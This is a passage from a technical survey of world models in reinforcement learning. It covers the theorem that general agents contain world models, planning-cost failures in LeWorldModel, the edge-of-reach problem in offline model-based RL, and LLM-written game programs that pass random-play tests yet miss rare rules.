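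The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal, which is a demanding requirement. Richens and colleagues tested agents that didn't meet it in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part, and shows that a much smaller family of goals is sufficient. Agents that choose at random still have to learn about their environment, but an observer can only recover a less accurate model from them.

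The theorem is consistent with value equivalence. In the example with A, B and C, one task allowed a line of models, and adding a second left only the true model. The theorem's varied goals have the same effect on a larger scale. MuZero learns each game with a single reward, so the theorem doesn't imply that its model must be accurate about moves it rarely considers. The theorem also doesn't imply that developers have to train on observations, because an agent could acquire an accurate model by learning a great many tasks.

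Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" way to build a general agent, and that learning such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model. Their theorem shows that competence implies an accurate model, but it doesn't follow that an accurate model makes an agent competent. The theorem also shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in such a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

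## Accurate prediction with a misleading planning cost: LeWorldModel

An accurate model is of little use to a planner that compares predicted outcomes by the wrong measure. This can easily happen with a *latent world model*, which predicts compressed internal representations instead of images or full states. MuZero's search can compare moves by predicted rewards and values, but many recent latent models learn from recordings without rewards, so their planners need another way to compare outcomes. Usually the planner receives a picture of the goal and measures how far each predicted outcome is from it, and this distance is called the *planning cost*.

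### Planning toward a picture

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model of this kind, with 15 million parameters. An encoder turns each image into a latent state of 192 numbers, and a predictor uses recent latent states and an action to predict the next one. Training minimises the squared distance between the predicted and actual latent states. The encoder could make this loss zero by turning every image into the same numbers, so a second term in the loss keeps the latent states spread out. Neither term requires the distance between two latent states to reflect how many steps it takes to get from one to the other.

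The planner works as follows:

1. It encodes the current image and the goal image.
2. It draws 300 random action sequences and predicts the latent state at the end of each.
3. It gives each sequence a cost, the squared straight-line distance between that latent state and the goal's.
4. It keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, draws 300 new ones similar to them, and repeats this for 30 rounds.
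5. The agent carries out the resulting plan, takes a new image and plans again.

Each plan covers 25 steps. If the goal is within 25 steps, some action sequences end near it and have a cost near zero. If the goal is 100 steps away, no sequence reaches it, and the planner has to use the cost to identify which of the reachable states lies on the way.

In TwoRoom, the simplest of the four test tasks, a dot moves between two rooms through a door. LeWorldModel did worst on this task relative to other methods, reaching about 87% of goals while they reached 97–100%. Maes and colleagues suggest that the term that spreads out the latent states doesn't suit such a simple environment and may leave the latent space less structured.

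### Good predictions, poor plans

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) attributes LeWorldModel's failures on distant goals to the planning cost. A newly trained copy of the model reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. To test whether inaccurate predictions caused the failures, Singh ran the model on recorded actions and compared its error with the error from assuming that nothing moves. The model's error was 9% as large after 25 steps and only 19% as large after 75 steps, which is three times as far as the planner looks ahead.

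The latent states also contained the information that the planner needed. A linear formula recovered the dot's position from them with an average error of 1.7 units, in an arena about 190 units across. But the distance between two latent states was a poor measure of the distance between the corresponding positions, with a correlation of only 0.43 over 7,140 pairs.

| True distance | Average latent distance |
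|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

When the dot is more than about 80 units from the goal, the cost barely changes with distance, and beyond 120 units it falls, so moving away from the goal can count as progress. The average cost falls by only about 4%, which seems too little to explain the failures by itself. Yet in 26 of the 37 failed episodes, the dot ended farther from the goal than it started.

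*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) shows what such averages hide by computing the cost at every position on a fine grid in TwoRoom. The cost formed a valley around the goal, as it should, but also false valleys far away, and in every failed episode the dot got stuck far from the goal. Within 12 pixels of one goal, the cost had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the length of the shortest path to it, but over the whole arena the correlation was −0.17.

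Their explanation is that the latent states lie near a curved surface, while the cost measures straight-line distance through the surrounding space. Suppose the latent states lie on a circular arc of radius 1, with the goal at one end and the agent 300 degrees away along the arc. The distance along the arc is 5.2, but the straight-line distance is only 1, the same as from a point 60 degrees from the goal. To reach the goal, the agent must pass the point opposite it, where the straight-line distance is 2. The squared cost therefore rises from 1 to 4 before it falls. A planner whose horizon covers only the first part of this route will keep the agent where it is.

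### Changing only the cost

Singh next tried two other costs without retraining the encoder or the predictor. The first is the distance between the positions that the linear formula recovers. The second comes from a small network that estimates how many steps apart two images are. Singh trained this network on pairs of images from the same recording, without any position data.

| Planning cost | Correlation with true distance | Effect of the wall on cost | Success, goals 100 steps away |
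|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 0.43 | −4% | 26% |
| Recovered position | 0.99 | none | 88% |
| Estimated steps | 0.82 | +24% | 98% |

With estimated steps as the cost, the planner also reached 98% of goals 25 steps away, so distant goals were no longer harder than near ones. When Singh cut the limit for distant goals from 150 steps to 50, the planner still reached 92% of them, compared with 20% with the original cost.

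The most successful cost was not the one that best matched true distance. Singh attributes this to the wall, which can put many steps between two nearby positions. The third column shows how much higher the cost is for pairs of positions separated by the wall than for pairs at the same true distance with no wall between them. This explanation is plausible, but the difference between 88% and 98% is only five episodes out of 50.

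On the checkpoint (saved version of the model) that Maes and colleagues released, the two new costs ranked in the opposite order. The planner reached 14% of distant goals with the original cost, 70% with the cost based on recovered position and 34% with the one based on estimated steps. Singh attributes the reversal to the step-estimating network being trained on latent states of real images but applied to predicted latent states during planning. This increased the network's error by 74% on the released checkpoint, compared with 3% on Singh's.

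However, the 34% comes from a version that Singh had also trained on predicted latent states, which cut the increase to 11%. Its average error on predicted states was 8.2 steps, compared with 12.9 for the network that reached 98% on Singh's checkpoint. The mismatch therefore doesn't fully explain the poor result, and average error seems to be an unreliable way to judge both planning costs and world models.

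### Accuracy and success across checkpoints

An earlier paper by Singh (2026), *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compares checkpoints that all plan with the original cost. The later paper adds a fourth checkpoint and measures how well latent distance follows true distance for all four. One-step error is again relative to the error from assuming that nothing moves.

| Checkpoint | One-step error | Rank correlation of latent and true distance | Success, 25 steps away | Success, 100 steps away |
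|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's third run | 0.83 | 0.87 | 78% | 80% |
| Singh's first run | not given | 0.85 | not given | 66% |
| Singh's fourth run | 0.12 | 0.45 | 94% | 26% |
| Released by Maes and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.42 | 84% | 14% |

For near goals, checkpoints with lower prediction error succeeded more often, although with 50 episodes per checkpoint the differences could be due to chance. For distant goals, the least accurate checkpoint did best by a wide margin. The results only loosely support Singh's description of success as running opposite to accuracy, because one of the four checkpoints has no error figure, and among the other three the most accurate came second. Ranking the checkpoints by success does give exactly the same order as ranking them by the quality of their latent distance.

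Singh also argues that the most accurate checkpoint becomes the best planner when the cost is sound. The results with recovered positions fit this argument, since the most accurate checkpoint reached 88% of distant goals and the only other checkpoint tested this way reached 70%. But Singh bases the argument on comparing that 88% with the least accurate checkpoint's 80%. The least accurate checkpoint used the original cost, and Singh reports no result for it with a better cost.

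These results come from one simple environment and one training run per checkpoint, and the checkpoints also differed in how the model received images and actions. Singh's earlier paper shows that results from a single checkpoint can mislead. In a test planned in advance, one checkpoint reached goals in the same room 39 percentage points more often than equally distant goals in the other room, a difference with about a one in 30 million probability of arising by chance. On a later checkpoint, the difference was −6 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

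### Other tasks and perfect predictions

You et al. provide the best test of whether the problem extends beyond TwoRoom. They studied all four LeWorldModel tasks, with 300 start-goal pairs at each of three distances. The other three tasks are Reacher, where a two-link arm must move into a given position, PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, and Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. In all four, latent distance rose with physical distance only over a short range and then levelled off.

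Their remedy takes a sample of recorded latent states, links each one to its nearest neighbours, and uses the length of the shortest path through these links as the planning cost. In the arc example, this would give a distance of about 5.2 instead of 1. On Reacher's most distant goals, the remedy raised the success rate from 81% to 100%.

They also replaced the predictor with the simulator itself, so every prediction was correct. The table shows success on the most distant goals in the three tasks where they did this, with 100 pairs per task.

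| Task | Original cost, learned predictor | Original cost, perfect predictor | Path cost, learned predictor | Path cost, perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| PushT | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

In TwoRoom, perfect predictions with the original cost slightly lowered success, and did so at both shorter distances too. With the path cost, perfect predictions helped on all three tasks, but many failures remained on Cube and PushT. You et al. suggest that contact explains these failures. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but cannot lift it.

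Model exploitation could in principle explain some of the failures with a learned predictor. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that such exploitation makes a low predicted cost weak evidence that a plan will work. You et al. tested this explanation with a cost that penalised predicted states far from any recorded state but kept straight-line distances. Compared with the original cost, it raised success by at most 14 points and often lowered it slightly. Switching to path distances then raised success by up to 53 more points.

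Other studies attribute some of the failures to different parts of the planner. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), which also used a real simulator as a perfect predictor, concludes that a world model can guide planning only if the target is near the end of the imagined trajectory. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang focus on the step of the plan at which the planner computes the cost. If the agent carries out only the first part of each plan before replanning, it may never reach the state at the end of the plan. Computing the cost at the end of the executed part instead fixed the failures on PushT and TwoRoom in their setup. This mismatch can't explain Singh's results, because Singh's agent carried out each plan in full.

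Better timing was not enough in a harder version of TwoRoom with a distant door. With the best latent cost that Vesessook and Yang tried, the agent reached 26.5% of goals. Giving it intermediate targets raised success to 79–93%.

A planner can also fail to find a good plan that the cost would have favoured. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) calls a failure a search error if another planner with the same model, cost and computing budget would avoid it. Making the planner hold each decision for a block of steps raised success in 10 of 13 additional settings, though the gain was statistically significant only on a maze task. When You and colleagues quadrupled the number of candidate sequences for LeWorldModel, success with the original cost rose by no more than 3.2 points.

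### Errors shared by all candidates

Predictions can also mislead a planner whose cost is sound, depending on which part of them is wrong. Min and colleagues start several action sequences from the same state and split the model's error into two parts. One part is the same for every sequence, and the other differs between them. If p is the predicted final latent state of a sequence, z is the actual one, and P and Z are the averages of p and z over all the sequences, then

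average of ‖p − z‖² = ‖P − Z‖² + average of ‖(p − P) − (z − Z)‖².

The split is exact because deviations from an average themselves average to zero. For example, suppose a latent state is a single number, the goal is 0, and two actions really lead to 2 and 4. The first action is better because it ends closer to the goal.

| | First action | Second action | Shared error | Differing error | Action chosen |
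|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 2 | 4 | | | first |
| Model 1 | 7 | 9 | 25 | 0 | first |
| Model 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.25 | second |
| Model 3 | −3 | −1 | 25 | 0 | second |

Models 1 and 2 show again that the less accurate model can lead to the better choice. Model 3 shows that a shared error can also be harmful. Shifting every prediction by −5 has the same effect on the choice as moving the goal from 0 to 5, which makes the second action look better.

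Min and colleagues applied this to four types of latent model on the same four tasks. For each task, they ran 300 action sequences from each of 256 starting states in the simulator and compared the results with the predictions. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. They then used the true outcomes to correct one part at a time. In six combinations, correcting the differing part improved both the ranking of the sequences and the quality of the top 30 more than correcting the shared part did, even though the differing part was smaller. Correcting the shared part was not clearly better on either measure in any combination.

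Which part is larger depends on the sequences. These 300 came from the last round of a planner's search, so they were probably similar to one another. With four sequences per start that varied more, the differing part was larger in 15 of 16 cases. In a separate test on LeWorldModel, where the agent carried out the average of the selected sequences, correcting the shared part also worked better on PushT and Reacher.

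Min and colleagues also applied the latent cost to the true outcomes instead of the predicted ones. For LeWorldModel, this raised the rank correlation between cost and physical distance to the goal from 0.46 to 0.98 on Reacher and from 0.19 to 0.63 on PushT, so much of the problem on those tasks came from the predictions. On Cube, the correlation stayed near zero for every model, so the cost itself was uninformative on that task.

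These corrections require knowing the outcome in advance, so an agent can't use them. To test whether training could achieve the same thing, Min and colleagues carried out 72 training runs, one for each combination of six objectives, four tasks and three seeds. Some objectives reduced the error in the differences between actions. But when agents acted on models from three of the objectives, the two new ones showed no confirmed gain in success over ordinary training of the same length. On Reacher, for instance, one objective reduced the error in these differences by 8%, but success changed by −2.3 points (uncertainty range −8.1 to +3.5).

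### When lower error does help

In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) trained existing models further in 18 configurations. Prediction error fell in all of them, but most of the clear improvements in action choice were on PushT. In one PushT configuration, a 23% reduction in error closed 57% of the gap between the model's choices and those it would have made with perfect predictions. In a Cube configuration, the same reduction closed only 8%, which was within the margin of error.

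Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the part of the cost error that can change the order of the candidates. Shifting and rescaling the predicted costs can't change that order, so they do both to fit the true costs as closely as possible, then measure the error that remains. Like decision-relevant prediction error in the gridworld, this measure leaves out harmless errors, but it doesn't require a list of relevant features. Reductions in this remaining error had a rank correlation of 0.82 with improvements in choice. Reductions in ordinary error were a weaker but still useful guide, with a correlation of 0.61.

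For every model and task Lu and colleagues tested, wrong predictions caused more bad choices than a misleading cost did. This is consistent with Singh's result, because Lu and colleagues looked only 25 steps ahead, where Singh's planner also did well. It is harder to reconcile with Min and colleagues' finding that the cost was uninformative on Cube, although the two studies used different candidates and criteria.

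Averaging the scores of three separately trained checkpoints and penalizing disagreement between them raised success on PushT from 89.6% to 92.0%. Giving a single checkpoint three times as many candidates did not help. Across nine preplanned comparisons, however, the average gain was only half a percentage point.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models*, changed the error in a different way, by storing a model's weights with 4 bits each instead of 32. For one model, compressing additional parts made the prediction error 4.2 times as large, but success stayed at 67%. For another model, two kinds of artificial error produced prediction errors within about 1% of each other, but success rates differed by 5.7 percentage points.

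In the same study, lower prediction error also went with better plans. Li and colleagues adjusted a compressed model to match the original's predictions more closely. Its prediction error fell by 34%, and the regret from its choices, measured with the original model's costs, fell by 57%. Its success rate rose from 71% to 85%, equal to the original model's.

Lower prediction error may also stop improving planning as training continues. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, continued training LeWorldModel on PushT for five passes through the data. The first pass cut the error by 32% and raised success from 90% to 94%. The error kept falling over the next four passes, but success did not rise further. Across the 15 checkpoints, one from each pass in three training runs, the correlation between error and success was −0.01, though these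 checkpoints covered only a narrow range of errors.

On TwoRoom, further training cut the error by 93% without any detectable gain in success, as would be expected if the planning cost caused most of the remaining failures. Cheung and He also found that the same model's success rate on Cube ranged from 58% to 84% depending on the planner's random seed. Further training raised success by at most 4.9 points on any of their tasks, so a comparison based on a single run could easily miss such a gain or show one that doesn't exist.

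## Failure with the true dynamics: offline reinforcement learning

Perfect predictions gave LeWorldModel's planner little help in TwoRoom because the planning cost was misleading. In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, perfect predictions made several agents far worse, even with the correct reward. Sims, Lu and colleagues discovered this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and traced it to how the agents used the model during training.

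### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline learning is attractive in fields such as medicine and robotics, where letting a half-trained agent experiment is expensive or dangerous. But the recordings don't show what follows from actions that nobody took. A world model offers a substitute, because the agent can try those actions in the model. Most methods use the same basic procedure:

1. A training procedure fits the model to the recordings. The model is usually an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks.
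2. Starting from recorded states, the current policy acts in the model for a few steps, often between one and five.
3. The agent updates its value estimates and its policy on a mixture of imagined and recorded transitions, then returns to step 2.

Practitioners keep the rollouts short because prediction errors compound. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, errors are especially serious offline because the agent can't correct them by collecting more data. Most methods therefore also reduce the reward wherever the model is uncertain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as

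penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × u,

where u estimates the model's uncertainty about a state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for u is the disagreement among the networks in the ensemble, which tends to be large where data are scarce.

This is a form of pessimism. If u is never smaller than the model's actual error, a suitable penalty ensures that a policy's penalized return in the model is no higher than its real return, so the policy can't get a falsely high score by exploiting the model's errors. In practice, u is only an estimate, so the guarantee may not hold.

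According to this argument, offline learning is ordinary reinforcement learning in an imperfect simulator. If so, a better model should lead to a better policy, and a perfect model should require no penalty.

### A perfect model and a collapse

Sims and colleagues tested this view by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and changing nothing else. Rollouts still started from recorded states and stopped after a few steps. The tasks came from D4RL, a standard benchmark, and involved training three simulated robots to move: the half-cheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. The recordings came from a moderately skilled policy (medium), from that policy's training (mixed), or from moderate and expert policies together (medium-expert).

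Scores in the table are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. MOBILE was a leading method that uses uncertainty penalties, and RAVL is the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

| Robot and recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
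| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

MOBILE's average fell from 96.7 to 38.5. Five of its nine scores dropped below 20, while two of the half-cheetah scores hardly changed.

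Sims and colleagues conclude that every method with this kind of penalty would fail in the same way. When the model is exact, there is no uncertainty to penalize, so all the penalties become zero and the methods reduce to the same procedure. This argument is convincing for methods with short rollouts. However, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) points out that MOReL, one of the methods Sims and colleagues list, uses rollouts of up to 500 steps, so the result may not apply to it.

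### Values that no update corrects

These agents learn an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s. After each transition, they update it:

Q(s, a) ← r + g × Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy would take there. Training pushes the policy toward the action with the highest estimate, so in effect the update uses the maximum over all actions at s′.

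The update changes the estimate for s using the estimate for s′. In a full episode, the agent then acts from s′ and can correct that estimate too. A short rollout stops before the agent can act from its last state. This does no harm if other rollouts reach the same state earlier and continue from it. But some states can be reached only at the last step, whatever the policy. Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states. The agent uses their values as targets but never updates them.

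A chain of three states, A, B and C, shows what can go wrong. Every rollout starts at A and lasts two steps, and the model is exact. The only move from A leads to B. At B, the agent can stop and collect a reward of 1, or continue to C for no reward. C offers three actions, all of which end the episode with no reward. With g = 0.9, the best plan is to stop at B, which makes A worth 0.9. Training can instead go as follows:

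1. A rollout passes through A and B and ends at C. The agent never acts at C, so its estimates for the three actions there keep their arbitrary starting values, say −5, 0 and 5.
2. The policy favours the action with the estimate of 5, although all three are worth 0.
3. The update for continuing from B to C gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Stopping is worth only 1, so the agent now prefers to continue.
4. The update for A gives 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, more than four times the true value.

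The agent now earns nothing. More rollouts of the same length don't help, because they all end at C. A third step would let the agent try the actions at C and find that they are worthless. The starting errors average zero, but taking the maximum selects the most favourable one, as it did when a planner chose among 1,000 equally good plans.

If the agent stored each value separately, the damage would stop there. But a neural network shares parameters among states, so raising the value of B can also raise the value of C. Suppose the value the network assigns to the best action at C is always 20% higher than the value it assigns to the move from B to C. Each update then multiplies the value of that move by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so after 100 updates it is more than 2,000 times as large.

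Values did explode in this way, exceeding 10 billion, when Sims and colleagues used a learned model without a penalty on D4RL. With g = 0.99, values this large would be correct under the model only if it predicted rewards of about 100 million per step. On the three datasets they checked, the average predicted reward was between 2.4 and 4.9 and never higher than the true average, so overpredicted rewards can't explain the explosion.

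Sims and colleagues tested their explanation on a simpler task, in which a point moves around a plane. The dynamics were exact, but rollouts lasted ten steps instead of the full 30. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training, then the policy began heading for places it had never tried. After about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states, and performance collapsed. When they corrected the values of only the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the states used in training, the agent learned the task.

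Since the dynamics were exact, the failure came from how the learning algorithm sampled the model and used those samples. The experiments don't show that accuracy itself is harmful. If the algorithm ran full episodes in the same model, it would be doing ordinary online reinforcement learning.

### Why penalties hid the fault

Developers introduced uncertainty penalties to deal with model errors, but the penalties also tend to lower the estimated values of edge-of-reach states. These states tend to be far from the recorded data, where the networks in an ensemble disagree most. In the chain, a penalty of 4 on the move to C would lower its estimated value from 4.5 to 0.5, and the agent would correctly stop at B. With an exact model, the penalty disappears and the estimate returns to 4.5.

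Sims and colleagues measured how closely the penalty used by MOPO, another well-known method, correlated with the disagreement among several value networks, which is high at edge-of-reach states. The correlations on three datasets were 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27. These modest correlations only partly support the idea that the penalties worked by discouraging visits to such states.

The results of RAVL are stronger evidence. It drops the penalty on model uncertainty and is pessimistic about values instead. It trains several value networks, usually ten, and each update uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

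Q(s, a) ← r + g × (lowest estimate of Q(s′, a′)).

The networks tend to give similar values for states they were trained on and different values for other states. If one of them gave the chosen action at C a value of −3, the update for moving there would be −2.7, and the agent would stop at B. The drawback of pessimism is that the agent would also stop there if C were in fact very valuable.

With learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3 across 12 D4RL datasets, close to MOBILE's 80.0. On the nine datasets in the table, RAVL averaged 93.8 with the learned model and 96.0 with the true dynamics. However, Sims and colleagues retuned one of RAVL's settings for the true dynamics. MOBILE had no equivalent setting to retune, because its penalty is zero with the true dynamics, whatever strength is chosen.

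The case for dropping uncertainty penalties is weaker when agents learn from images. On an image-based benchmark, RAVL averaged 37.6, compared with 35.5 for the method it was based on, a small difference given how much the results varied between runs. Sims and colleagues also kept an uncertainty penalty on this benchmark because it improved performance. They acknowledge that models for the main offline benchmarks are highly accurate, and that in other settings model errors and edge-of-reach states could cause problems at the same time.

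### Longer rollouts

Later work supports the finding that short rollouts can inflate values, and increasingly uses longer rollouts as a remedy. Ni and colleagues explain why longer rollouts help. After a rollout of H steps, the value estimate for the starting state consists of H predicted rewards plus g^H times the estimate for the last state. With g = 0.99, the last estimate's weight is 0.95 after five steps, 0.37 after 100 and less than 0.01 after 500. An arbitrary value at the end of a long rollout therefore has little effect on the starting state's estimate.

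NEUBAY, the method Ni and colleagues propose, has no uncertainty penalty. It trains 100 models and ends a rollout when they disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Rollouts often lasted between 64 and 512 steps. NEUBAY also normalises the signals inside each network to prevent errors from exploding over such long rollouts.

NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL datasets. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 99th percentile of disagreement in the data, which cut rollouts short, the average fell to 45.1, and at the 90th percentile it fell to 22.5. The failed agents' value estimates were far too high, as Sims and colleagues' account predicts. These experiments support the account, but they used learned models and so did not repeat the test with true dynamics.

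Longer rollouts haven't made pessimism unnecessary. The best pessimistic method averaged 83.6 on the same 12 datasets. NEUBAY was among the best methods on only three of 15 datasets that covered a narrow range of behaviour. Adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score on one Hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8. But heavy penalties lowered its average score, and the best penalty strength varied between datasets. Ni and colleagues followed common practice and tuned their method by testing policies in the real environment, which a developer with only recorded data can't do.

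*ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends rollouts to the end of the episode, which can be 1,000 steps away, so it needs no value estimate for the last state. The paper reports that other models get worse at this length because their errors accumulate. ADM-v2 also uses an uncertainty penalty, and Ni and colleagues note that its longest rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong and could do harm when it was weak.

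Another way to limit compounding errors is to make fewer predictions. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park et al., 2025) trains a model to predict the result of a whole sequence of actions at once. If each prediction covers ten actions, a rollout of 100 steps requires ten predictions. The method, MAC, needs no uncertainty penalty, but it still uses the model cautiously, because the agent chooses only among action sequences that resemble the recorded ones.

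*MAC-v2* (Park and Levine, 2026) applies the same approach to images, where earlier offline methods typically used five-step rollouts. Lengthening the rollouts from 10 to 50 and then 100 steps improved performance on one puzzle task. An older method showed no comparable improvement with longer rollouts, so length alone was not enough. On five easier puzzle tasks, MAC-v2 succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 22% for the best earlier method.

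### When the model really is the problem

Model errors remain a common explanation for the failure of offline agents. For example, *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) says that policies trained in a learned model often perform badly because of model errors. This explanation may well be right for tasks that are harder to model than those in D4RL.

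Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, studied MBPO, the online method that the offline procedure is based on. An online agent keeps collecting real data, so it can correct its mistakes. On six tasks in the OpenAI Gym benchmark, adding single-step imagined rollouts helped the agent learn. But on six of 15 tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite benchmark, the agent never did better than a random policy, although the same algorithm learned without the imagined data.

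In the six failed tasks, the model's one-step error settled above 25% of the size of the correct prediction, and above 100% in the hopper tasks. In the Gym tasks, it settled well below 25%. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tried to correct overestimated values, but neither this nor their other remedies worked consistently across tasks. Shortening the rollouts was not an option, since they were already at the minimum length.

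Uncertainty penalties can also fail to identify dangerous actions. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), which examines these penalties for collision avoidance, points out that no general result guarantees that a model is uncertain where an action is dangerous. In its experiments, the model's uncertainty was high in open space, while signals based on distance sensors rose near boundaries. A planner that penalised uncertainty would therefore have steered away from open space.

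## A game program that passes its test and loses: LLM-written code world models

Most of the models in the earlier cases were neural networks, whose errors are usually spread over many predictions. A *code world model* is an environment's rules written as an executable program, here by a language model. Such a program can be exactly right except where one missing rule applies. Its average accuracy is then almost perfect, even if that rule decides who wins.

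### From written rules to tree search

The agent in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) first plays five complete games with random moves. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the records of these games and the rules in plain English, then writes a Python program with functions that list the legal moves, update the position after a move, recognise the end of the game and give the reward.

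The system turns every recorded move into automatic tests, which check that the program gives the same next position, legal moves and rewards as the record. If a test fails, the language model gets the error message and revises the program. *Transition accuracy* is the share of tests that the program passes. Revision stops at 100% accuracy or after 500 attempts. Monte Carlo tree search then uses the program to choose moves in the game, running 1,000 simulations before each one.

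A language model that picks moves directly often breaks the rules. In a chess variant that Lehrach and colleagues invented, Gemini 2.5 Pro forfeited 92 of 100 games as one player and 97 of 100 as the other because it failed to give a valid move. Across ten games, four of them new, an agent using an LLM-written game program beat or matched Gemini in nine. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that search can use a program as soon as it runs, but strong play depends on the program's rules being correct.

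Lehrach and colleagues separately measured accuracy on 10,000 moves from games that included skilled players, but they did not use this measurement to accept or reject programs. Their backgammon programs were 99.93% accurate on these moves. In their detailed results, however, their agent lost 92% of backgammon games when it went first and 93% when it went second. This contradicts their statement that it played about as well as an agent that searched with the true rules in all five games without hidden information. They don't investigate why it lost, so it is unclear whether the programs' 0.07% error rate is the cause.

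### When random games are enough

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examines whether a program that passes such a test is good enough to plan with. Models from the GPT-5.4 family wrote the programs, and the test was usually about 40 random games. The method worked well on familiar games. In Connect Four, search using a program written by GPT-5.4-mini won 29 of 30 games against GPT-5.4-mini choosing moves directly.

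On three less familiar games, every program that passed the test was also right about almost every state that search visited. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked an accepted program on all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect search. Testing a program on 40 random games therefore seems to be enough for small games with complete rules.

The test can miss a rule that rarely applies in random play but often applies in skilled play. Such rules were hard to find. Aguilar Martín tried six extra rules in Connect Four and a chess variant on a 5-by-5 board. The four with a strong effect on skilled play also decided at least 12% of random games, so a test of 40 games would almost certainly include games where they applied.

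### A tiebreak at move 100

The 5-by-5 chess variant offered a better opportunity because games between skilled players last longer than random games. Only 3% of random games reached the 100-move limit, compared with 43% of skilled games. Aguilar Martín changed the rule for games that reach the limit with both generals still on the board. These had been draws, but now the player with more pieces wins.

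This rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. Aguilar Martín says it decides about half of skilled games. That seems too high, since only 43% reached the limit without the tiebreak, and only 27.5% did in another set of 120 skilled games. Even so, skilled players reach the limit far more often than random ones.

To isolate the effect of the tiebreak, Aguilar Martín gave one agent a handwritten program that was correct except for the missing tiebreak. The agent's opponent used the same search with the true rules. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Aguilar Martín then repeated the experiment with programs that GPT-5.4-mini wrote, 20 from rules without the tiebreak and 20 from complete rules.

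| Agent's program | Passed the test | Score against the true rules |
|---|---|---|
| True rules | | 0.495 |
| Handwritten, no tiebreak | when the sample lacked the tiebreak | 0.404 |
| LLM-written, incomplete rules | 9 of 20 | 0.345 |
| LLM-written, complete rules | 20 of 20 | 0.471 |

The handwritten program lowered the agent's score by 0.091 points per game (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.117), even though the program was right about at least 98% of the states that search visited.

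The nine LLM-written programs that passed did even worse, and each scored lower than the true rules did in the matching games. They may also have contained other mistakes. Ten of the 20 samples of random games included a game that ended with the tiebreak, and all ten programs written from those samples failed the test. Of the ten programs whose samples lacked the tiebreak, nine passed and one failed because it got other rules wrong.

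### How often the test misses a rule

The probability of missing a rule follows from how rarely random play triggers it. If a random game triggers the rule with probability r, it fails to do so with probability 1−r. The probability that none of N independent games triggers it is therefore

(1−r)^N.

If no game triggers the rule, a program without it agrees with every record, so no score based only on these records can distinguish it from the correct program. Let c be the *play cost*, the average score an agent loses by using the program without the rule. If the test accepts this program whenever it misses the rule and rejects it otherwise, then

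expected harm = c × (1−r)^N.

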